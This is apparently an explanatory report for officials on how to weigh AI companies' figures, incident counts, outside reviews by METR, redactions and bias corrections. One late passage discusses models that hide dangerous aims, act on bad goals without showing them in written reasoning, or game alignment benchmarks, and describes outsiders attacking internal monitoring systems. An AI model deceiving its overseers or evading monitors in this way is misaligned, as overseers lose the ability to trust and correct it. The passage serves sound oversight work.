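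Bergson and colleagues' figures and OpenAI's measure different things. Bergson and colleagues counted cases among psychiatric patients, over more than three years, in which a chatbot had made psychosis worse. OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, among all its users in a single week. OpenAI's 0.01%, though close to the hospital study's 0.013%, is a share of messages. The hospital search could also find only patients whose clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes, so the true number may be much higher. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias.

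*AI in Psychotherapy*, a 2026 paper, applies the October 2025 rates to a later total of 900 million users and gets 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania. This assumes that the rate stayed the same while ChatGPT gained 100 million users. The paper also miscalculates the number of messages. It states that 2.4 million of users' 2.4 billion messages show signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.01% of 2.4 billion is 240,000. The same error makes its figure for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, 12 million, ten times too high.

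### Crash reports without mileage

One of the longer-running official counts of AI incidents covers cars. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. The requirement covers both fully automated driving and "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

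The definitions are good because they leave companies little room to decide that an awkward event doesn't count. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), "crash" covers any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A company must report a qualifying crash once it learns of it from any source, including news reports and lawsuits, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

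According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the public can't calculate crash rates from the order's data alone. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 100 crashes and another reports 20. If the first drove 50 million miles and the second 2 million, the company with fewer crashes has five times the crash rate. NHTSA noted when it first released the data that manufacturers held this information, but the agency still doesn't collect it under the order.

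Companies also differ in how well they detect crashes. A car that transmits its data can alert the manufacturer to a crash almost at once, while the maker of a less connected car may learn of one only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better equipment may report more crashes for this reason alone. Comparing counts therefore puts the companies that monitor their cars most closely at a disadvantage.

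Trends are also unreliable, because NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hits an automated car and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. Usually only one company now has to report each crash. A drop in reports after that date may come entirely from these changes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, tried to use the data to compare automated cars with human drivers. In its comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) says it excluded 25% of the unique records because the event wasn't on a public road, a human was driving, or there had been no crash. It then dropped 78% of the remaining crashes because they were milder than the crashes people usually report to the police. This left about 165 of every 1,000 records. IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location, which would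 also help to separate quiet suburbs from busy city centres.

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged. It describes the order as an early-warning tool for finding defects, which doesn't require a rate because a single crash can reveal a fault that justifies a recall. The defence is reasonable, but it also means nobody should use the raw counts to rank companies by safety.

### What three AI laws require

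Newer laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to report incidents, but they differ in what counts and how quickly a report is due:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | "Critical safety incidents", such as injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, or a catastrophic harm | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | "Serious incidents", including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure |
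| When | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases to a suitable authority, such as the police | The state, with oversight by an office in its Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

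*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the laws as they stood in January 2026. Legislators may have amended them since, so an official should check the current text before relying on a deadline.

The definitions differ, so the resulting counts won't be comparable. If a person died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the death could be a serious incident in the EU, where the definition includes deaths that an AI system indirectly led to. It would probably fall outside California's definition, which concentrates on catastrophic risks and loss of control. A stolen model that caused injuries in several countries could appear in all three counts, and adding them up would then count it three times.

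The laws also largely let developers decide whether to report total usage and how hard to look for incidents. A California report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, but it needn't include a usage total. Large developers in the state must describe how they identify incidents, but the law sets no minimum standard for looking, so, as with the cars, a developer that monitors its models poorly could report the fewest incidents.

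A report of zero incidents is hardest to judge when a company uses a model only internally, because no customers or outside researchers are in a position to notice a problem. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification in either California's or New York's law. California's law protects some employees who blow the whistle, but they found no such protection in New York's.

### Counts taken from the news

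Databases built from news reports can catch incidents that companies don't disclose or that no law covers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to find news articles about AI harms and group those about the same event. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, relies on submissions that human editors review. Unlike a raw count of press coverage, both have a rule for handling duplicate reports.

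But such databases measure journalists' attention as well as incidents. If the number of incidents stays the same but newspapers cover one in ten this year and two in ten the next, the count doubles. A lawsuit against a famous company is far more likely to make the news than a private harm in a country with few technology reporters. Press reports can also be wrong, as with the supposed flood of AI-generated abuse images, although two Bloomberg reporters exposed that mistake.

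Official and press-based counts are more useful together, because their overlap gives a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose an official register lists 40 incidents, a press database lists 30 of the same kind, and 12 appear in both. The press found 12 of the 40 official cases, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total, and about 42 are in neither list.

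This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. It usually does, because a death is more likely than a minor fault to reach both a regulator and a newspaper, and under rules like NHTSA's a news story can trigger an official report. The estimate therefore tends to be too low, so an official should treat 100 as a cautious minimum.

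## Having outsiders check a figure

An outsider can check a developer's figure by reading the developer's account of its method, recomputing the figure from the developer's data, inspecting how those data were collected, or measuring the same thing independently. These checks are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and each usually needs more access than the one before.

Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot uses 0.30 Wh per prompt. A reviewer reads the method and confirms that the figure is a mean and includes cooling. The company then hands over its data, which show 30 million kilowatt-hours and 100 billion prompts. That gives 0.30 Wh, but 20 billion of the "prompts" are automatic calls that no user made. Dividing by the other 80 billion gives 0.375 Wh. On a visit, the reviewer finds that one of six equally busy halls has no electricity meter, and including its share brings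 the figure to 0.45 Wh. The reviewer then installs separate meters and discovers that the company's meters read 10% too low, so the true figure is 0.50 Wh, though the company may have been honest throughout.

| Check | Access needed | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the method | A written description | Wrong quantity, narrow system boundary, misleading average | Any step where the company departed from its description |
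| Recomputing | The data and the formula | Arithmetic mistakes, miscounted answers, odd exclusions | False or missing records |
| Inspecting collection | Staff, questionnaires, meters, logs | Leading questions, poor detectors, unmetered machines | Whatever the company keeps out of sight |
| Measuring independently | The model, the machines or the site | Invented data, faulty instruments | Mistakes in the outsider's own setup; other versions and periods |

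Independent measurement isn't always possible. Nobody can rerun last year's incidents, and repeating a large training run would cost too much, so outsiders can usually do no more than inspect past events. If the figure is a score on a public benchmark, an outsider who can use the model can measure it directly. "Independently reviewed" could describe any of the four checks, so an official who sees the phrase should ask what the reviewer had access to.

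### An unaltered record can still be wrong

Some technical safeguards protect a record without showing that it is accurate. A developer can compute a hash of its electricity log and give the hash to a regulator on the day it closes the log. If anyone later changes a single digit, the log will no longer match the hash. A digital signature can show who issued a document.

These methods establish a record's integrity, meaning that it hasn't changed, but they can't establish that it was true to begin with. In the example above, the company could have hashed and signed its log correctly even if one hall had no meter.

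A regulator can still use a hash to hold a developer to a list of tests chosen in advance, like the one CAISI drew up for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the regulator must accept only one list per model, or a company could submit several and later reveal whichever suited it.

### The survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

One of the best-documented outside checks of a developer's evidence is METR's review of a staff survey at Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research, including AI research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR obtained the survey questions and details of the follow-up, and reported its findings in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D"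 section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%.

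Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

That sentence was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though it believed this person "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. One answer hardly changes the total, but readers of the public report could not have found the mistake from the report alone.

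METR had other objections. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so anyone who had misread the question in the other direction was not corrected. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had received only summaries of them. Staff could read in the survey's title and opening that their answers would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and a label referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools made them faster.

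METR rated the sample size as only a minor issue. That seems right, since a thousand employees answering the same question still couldn't have reported a risk of 1%. METR considered a gap in the reasoning more serious. AI could greatly accelerate research while humans still chose the direction of that research, so showing that a model can't fully replace researchers doesn't rule out the danger.

METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk and that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's report.

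An official can safely cite this review as finding the risk very low on evidence other than the survey, but could easily misquote it as confirming Anthropic's report or rejecting its conclusion. According to METR's *Updates*, the review appeared on 8 May 2026, so METR could draw on months of experience that Anthropic didn't have when it released the model. A reviewer would have no such public experience to draw on for a model that a company uses only internally.

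The review led to corrections. METR published its original assessment alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, including a clear statement about the missing answer. For future surveys, it recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

### What METR found in November 2026, and what it could publish

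METR later had much more information. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. By that account, METR recomputed and inspected Anthropic's data but took no measurements of its own from the unreleased models.

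Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence includes a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, and other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also estimated, with low confidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

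The private documents also clarified an earlier public statement. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.2. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

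In its November findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full version. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) argued that a good reason not to publish material isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee in confidence,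 and asked to receive the report in confidence by 11 December.

### Evidence that only the reviewer has seen

When a reviewer can't publish the evidence, the reader has the reviewer's word for it. How far that word should change the reader's mind depends on how often the reviewer would reach the same conclusion if it were false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this conclusion if true / chance of this conclusion if false)

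Suppose an official thinks a claim is as likely as not, and a reviewer with secret evidence would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The reviewer's endorsement multiplies the odds by 4.5, which raises the official's confidence from 50% to 82%. The secret evidence may be strong enough to justify 98%, but the official can't be that confident without seeing it. If a second reviewer saw the same material, also endorsed the claim, and made mistakes independently of the first, the official's confidence would rise to about 95%. This is a good argument for Byrne's request, especially if the committee could appoint an expert to read the report on its behalf.

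These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured METR's error rate. An official can still ask whether the conclusion was awkward for the company. METR's estimate went further than Anthropic's public statement in August, which suggests that METR wasn't just trying to please Anthropic. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of faster progress, so the finding wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interests.

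It also helps to separate what the public evidence supports from what depends on the secret part. The published benchmark trend is fair evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Officials should record "about twice as fast", and especially the 80% attributed to AI, as METR's judgement. They shouldn't try to produce a better estimate from the unredacted evidence alone. Anthropic chose what to remove, so the remaining evidence isn't a random sample, and an estimate based on it could be too high or too low. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows where the gaps are.

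### How to judge a redaction

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) offers a useful test for redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed fairly little, mostly technical details of training, and had marked each gap. METR found the redactions reasonable. It also asked Anthropic to summarise one important redacted passage, and Anthropic added some of that information to the public version.

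The November 2026 redactions look worse by the same test. They covered most of the best evidence, and METR's conclusions depended on it. Anthropic's commercial reason for them may be genuine, and there is also a safety argument, since helping rivals go faster could raise the risks METR was studying. But this reasoning also lets the company that benefits from secrecy decide how much to withhold. Brinsa reports that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

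A report without redactions may still rely on unpublished evidence. Anthropic's February report contained no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a survey that the company never published. Officials should therefore ask what evidence a company left out, as well as what it redacted.

The terms of access determine what a reviewer's silence means. METR has worked under several sets of terms:

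| Review | What the company could do | What METR could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | That the review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything (it hadn't) |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Redact its own non-public information; leave without announcement before approving any of it | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions |
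| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

The May report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company approved which of its non-public information could appear, but none had the right to approve the report itself. METR stated that, except where noted, it knew of no redactions important to its conclusions. That was a subjective judgement, and METR did leave out some interesting supporting details. A more serious weakness is that companies could withdraw quietly, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when the results looked bad.

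### Reviewers who need to be invited back

Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also had $71 million in new funding commitments by August 2026, so no single company can easily cut off its funding. However, a company can refuse to give it access for the next evaluation.

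METR admits in its May report that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the project's design and some of its judgements. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions, and its criticism of the February survey suggests that it can be blunt when it has good grounds. But officials shouldn't take the absence of a ranking, or of criticism on a minor point, as evidence that METR had nothing to report.

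Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial condition, but it's less clear whether it meets the operational one, because it can't assess Anthropic's internal research without Anthropic's help. Anthropic announced in the same post that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. That makes it harder to hide something from the team, but Anthropic can presumably still end the arrangement.

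Giving outsiders access also carries risks for companies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a company has some reason to worry about how many outsiders hold its secrets.

### Grading the audit

If every reviewer negotiates separate terms, readers have to check those terms each time. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, wants a common scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and more than thirty co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels; the higher the level, the more confidence readers can have in an audit's findings. The paper also calls for auditors to have secure access to non-public information and to examine whole companies, including how they use models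 internally and make safety decisions.

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Level 1 roughly matches current practice, in which outside testing is limited and access to models is restricted. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", presumably strong enough for states that don't trust each other to rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally, so at first the scale would mainly spread existing practice to companies that do less.

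A grade would still be useful, because it would quickly show an official how thoroughly the auditor had been able to investigate. It would describe the audit and not the company's safety, so a thorough Level 3 audit could end in a damning report. A grade for a whole company also wouldn't show whether the auditor had checked a particular number, so the official would still need to know whether anyone had recomputed that number, inspected how the data were collected or repeated the measurement.

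AVERI will have to show its independence too. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and its donors include employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presents these employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability. That may be true, but readers of an audit should know who the auditor's donors are and where they work.

### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on donations. It can draw on classified knowledge when it tests a model, which matters for questions about weapons, and it may be able to protect company secrets under stricter rules than a non-profit can. But it is part of a government that may also want its own country's AI industry to succeed, and it may not publish everything it finds.

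Most of all, an institute needs a model to test. In September 2026, Ruberry reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Less than three months later, the government said in a written answer to Parliament that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models" before their release (Reed and Elmore, *USA: Anthropic*, 2026). Both can be true, because the answer doesn't claim that AISI tests every model. Anyone who wants to rely on AISI's testing should therefore find out which version it tested, for which dangers, and whether it finished before the release.

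In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), British MPs asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing. The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further and expects developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). But the Code is voluntary, and free access to a model doesn't necessarily include the data behind a company's figures.

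Public and private checkers work together. METR, for example, lists AISI as a partner and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. When public and private checkers agree on a figure, they may therefore be relying on the same tests.

### Claims that testing can't settle

Even a reviewer with full access may lack a good method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but training may have taught the model only to do well on those tests. Cotra sees this as a reason to publish the evidence about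 risk, since experts can't develop common standards from private judgements.

Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model hiding a dangerous aim can give the same answers as a harmless one, and this is true whether the company or an outsider runs the behavioural test. METR met a version of this problem in its 2025 review. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but replied that the model might act on bad goals without spelling them out in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests wouldn't necessarily reveal this. METR thought such behaviour unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but that reason gets weaker as models improve.

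Asking a developer about training can reveal problems that tests of behaviour can't. If a developer has trained a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, that reasoning is much weaker evidence of what the model is doing, and an outsider who only watches the model work could miss the problem. METR therefore asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions behind METR's review, and followed up on how far training could have affected the model's written reasoning. METR still had to take the company's word for the answers, and couldn't publish them. But a whistleblower can more easily contradict a specific written answer than a general statement that the model is safe.

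Outsiders can also test the safeguards around a model. METR had a staff member spend three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026. In October it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Such a test can prove that a safeguard is vulnerable, but finding nothing in three weeks would have shown only that any vulnerabilities were hard for those attackers to find in that time.

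## Deciding how much weight a figure gets

An official who receives a figure from a company usually has some other idea of the true value, perhaps from outside estimates or similar products. When the two disagree, the official can believe the company, ignore it, or settle on something in between. A simple model gives a way to calculate where in between, and it makes the official write down assumptions that other people can dispute. It starts from this equation:

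report = true value + bias + random error

Random error changes each time the company repeats the measurement. Bias stays the same, like the electricity missing from a total because one hall has no meter. The official begins with a prior estimate, made without the company's figure, then subtracts the expected bias from the report and averages the two:

final estimate = (prior / V₁ + corrected report / V₂) / (1 / V₁ + 1 / V₂)

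V₁ and V₂ are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the prior and the corrected report, respectively, and measure how uncertain each is. V₂ is the variance of the bias plus the variance of the random error. Each estimate's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so halving its standard deviation quadruples its weight.

Hiding the method increases V₂, since the official can't tell how large the bias is, and more data of the same kind barely helps. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the bias and 0.3 for the random error in one month's figure, which gives a combined standard deviation of 0.58. Averaging 100 months of figures cuts the random part to 0.03, but the combined standard deviation is still 0.50 because the official still doesn't know whether the company's meters cover every hall.

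Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) use much the same formula in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* to combine medical studies of uneven quality. They warn that a confidence interval covering only random error is misleading when there is reason to suspect bias. A very narrow margin of error is therefore not a good reason to trust a company's figure if the method behind it is unknown.

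### Working it out for 0.34 watt-hours

Companies' figures are more likely to be off by a factor than by a fixed amount, so it makes sense to do the calculation in natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On that scale, a standard deviation of 0.7 means roughly a factor of two in either direction, 0.5 means a factor of 1.65, and 0.1 means about 10%.

Suppose an official wants to know how much electricity a ChatGPT query uses on average. Before reading Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh, the official's best guess was 0.8 Wh, with a standard deviation of 0.7 Wh. All the inputs except Altman's figure are illustrative. Random error is zero in this example because it should be tiny in an average over billions of queries.

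| | Method hidden | Method disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected understatement | 1.5 times | None |
| Report after correction | 0.51 Wh | 0.34 Wh |
| Uncertainty about bias | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight on the report | 66% | 98% |
| Final estimate | 0.59 Wh | 0.35 Wh |
| 95% range | 0.27 to 1.3 Wh | 0.28 to 0.42 Wh |

For the hidden method, the logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223 and that of 0.51 is −0.673. The variances are 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.5² = 0.25, so the calculation is:

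(−0.223 / 0.49 − 0.673 / 0.25) / (1 / 0.49 + 1 / 0.25) = −0.521

Converting back from logarithms gives a median likely value of 0.59 Wh. A planner who wants to multiply by the number of queries should use the mean, about 0.65 Wh, which is higher because the high values are further from the median than the low ones.

In this example, OpenAI would gain from disclosing its method if its figure is sound. The official's final estimate is 74% above the company's figure when the method is hidden, but only 2% above it when the method is disclosed.

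The result depends heavily on the bias the official assumes:

| Expected understatement | Estimate if uncertainty is 0.25 | If 0.5 | If 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 Wh | 0.45 Wh | 0.60 Wh |
| 1.5 times | 0.54 Wh | 0.59 Wh | 0.69 Wh |
| 2 times | 0.69 Wh | 0.72 Wh | 0.76 Wh |
| 3 times | 0.99 Wh | 0.94 Wh | 0.87 Wh |

In the middle column, the estimate roughly doubles, from 0.45 to 0.94 Wh, although the company's figure stays the same. The formula converts a judgement about a company's bias into an estimate, but it can't measure that bias, so an official who gives the estimate without the judgement has produced another opaque figure. If the decision would be the same at 0.37 and 0.99 Wh, though, nobody needs to settle which row is right.

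The final estimate also depends on the prior. Epoch AI and Jegham et al. estimate that a typical or short text query uses 0.3 to 0.42 Wh. An official who wanted a figure for only such queries might start from 0.4 Wh instead of 0.8 Wh. With the method undisclosed, the final estimate would then be 0.47 Wh. The prior must not come from a source that relied on the company's own figure, or that figure will count twice.

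### Where the assumed bias comes from

Turner and colleagues offer a procedure that keeps the assumed bias from being a pure guess. The analyst first writes down the exact question to be answered, then describes an ideal version of each study, with the same aim but no mistakes in execution. The analyst then compares the real study with the ideal one to judge its rigor, and compares the ideal one with the question to judge the study's relevance.

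An official could apply this to Altman's figure. What OpenAI chose to measure might leave out idle machines or long tasks, so the official might expect even a perfect measurement of it to be too low by a factor of 1.3, with an uncertainty of 0.4. OpenAI might also have missed some meters or miscounted some queries, which the official might expect to add a further factor of 1.15, with an uncertainty of 0.3. The factors multiply to about 1.5. If the two problems are independent, their variances add, so the combined uncertainty is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. These are the values in the worked case, and a colleague who disagrees with them can say which part is wrong.

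An official may think the true value is either 0.34 Wh, if Altman counted everything, or about 0.58 Wh, if he counted only the AI chips. That official shouldn't use a single bell curve, because the average of the two, 0.46 Wh, isn't a value the official thinks possible. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes an alternative, the statistician Verde's model, which gives each study a probability of being biased and mixes a biased version of it with an unbiased one.

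Correcting for bias can increase an estimated effect as well as reduce it. Turner and colleagues tried their method on eight studies of a treatment that protects the later babies of Rhesus-negative mothers. Only one study was a randomised trial, and many compared the treated women with earlier patients. Adjusting for the biases, as estimated by experts, made the combined effect about 10% larger and almost tripled its variance. Turner and colleagues also reject the common practice of weighting each study by a quality score, partly because a score doesn't show the direction of the bias.

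The same field has a way to handle studies that don't explain their methods well enough. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* adds a bias term, with its own mean and variance, to every trial whose risk of bias is high or unclear. It leaves a result uncorrected only when the trial has been shown to have a low risk of bias, which seems a fair default for companies' figures as well.

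### The best of ten results

Turner and colleagues leave selective reporting out of their model and advise analysts to deal with it first. Selective reporting creates a bias even when every measurement is made honestly.

Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score. The scores differ only by chance, but the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The average excess is about 0.6 standard deviations for the best of two, 1.2 for the best of five and 2.5 for the best of a hundred, so the first few extra attempts add the most.

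If ten versions of a model each have a true score of 80%, the standard deviation of their scores on 200-question tests is 2.8 points, so the best of the ten would average about 84%. That assumes each version gets fresh questions. If all ten answer the same 200 questions, part of the luck is common to all of them, and the gain from selection is smaller.

If Meta's 27 private versions on LMArena had all been equally good, and their scores had the margin of about 20 points that Singh and colleagues found for their own test models, the best would have scored about 20 points too high by luck alone. The versions weren't identical, so some of the top version's lead was probably real.

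If an official knows that a company tried ten versions and published the best score, they can subtract 1.5 standard deviations from it as expected bias. Without knowing the number of versions, they have to allow for anything from no correction to a large one, which again widens the uncertainty. Checking how much the company's results vary won't reveal the selection, because the best of ten varies only about 0.6 times as much as a single result. A company that always selects will therefore have a steadier record than one that never does.

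Companies can choose which method to report, as well as which result. If Google had published only the lowest of its four defensible figures for a Gemini prompt, the choice of method alone would have made the published figure lower than the most complete one by a factor of 2.4.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, works out how a rational reader should respond when someone else selects the evidence. A salesman has many pieces of data about a product, but the buyer has time for only a few, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, if a company ran twenty benchmarks and its launch report shows five, the reader should assume that the other fifteen results were no better than the worst of the five.

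### What silence is worth

A company that publishes nothing has still given the official some evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why using the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie, but can be vague. If the seller claims there are at least six, a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

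Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the reasoning with students who can reveal or withhold their grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so an employer will treat each of them as a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until everyone has disclosed except those with the worst possible grade, who have nothing to gain either way.

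Economists call this unravelling, and Milgrom reaches the same result in a model meant to cover regulated firms and regulators as well as salesmen. Unravelling would make disclosure rules almost unnecessary. But most companies in the 2025 transparency index did not disclose the energy and water used in their final training run, so at least one of the theory's assumptions must fail for AI. Grossman assumes that buyers can check a seller's statements at no cost, and Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something, but an official usually can do neither.

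In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information that competitors couldn't use. One answer, as Smith explains it, is that a manager may have nothing to disclose and no way to prove that. Companies with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for companies with no results.

If a quarter of the students in the earlier example haven't received their grades, then in equilibrium students who know their average is below 2.67 stay silent. They are a third of those who have grades, and so a quarter of all students. The silent half therefore contains equal numbers of students without grades, who would average 3.0, and students with poor grades, who average 2.33. Together they average 2.67, which is the grade below which students do better by staying silent. The employer should mark silent students down from 3.0 to 2.67, but not to 2.0.

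The same model can put a number on a silent AI company. Take the earlier prior of 0.8 Wh per query, and suppose that a company which knows its figure publishes it only when doing so lowers the official's estimate:

| Chance that the company has no figure | Official's estimate if it stays silent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 Wh |
| 25% | 1.2 Wh |
| 5% | 1.8 Wh |

Silence is therefore a much worse sign when the company almost certainly has the data. An official can ask the company in writing whether it has measured the quantity. If the company truthfully says no, it had no result to withhold, but if it says yes or refuses to answer, the official should use a lower row of the table.

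A party may also stay silent because disclosure would harm it. Smith notes that this harm explains silence better than ignorance does when managers clearly have the information, such as a breakdown of their own earnings. If a student lost the equivalent of 0.3 grade points by revealing a grade, everyone below 2.6 would stay silent. Training compute seems to fit this explanation, because a developer nearly always knows how many chips it used and for how long, but may fear that rivals would learn from the number. Energy use on rented machines fits Dye's explanation better, because the cloud provider may hold the only records.

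It also matters how many companies withhold a figure. If only one company out of thirteen won't publish it, an official can reasonably suspect that its figure is bad. If eleven won't, they can't all be much worse than average, because their figures make up most of the average.

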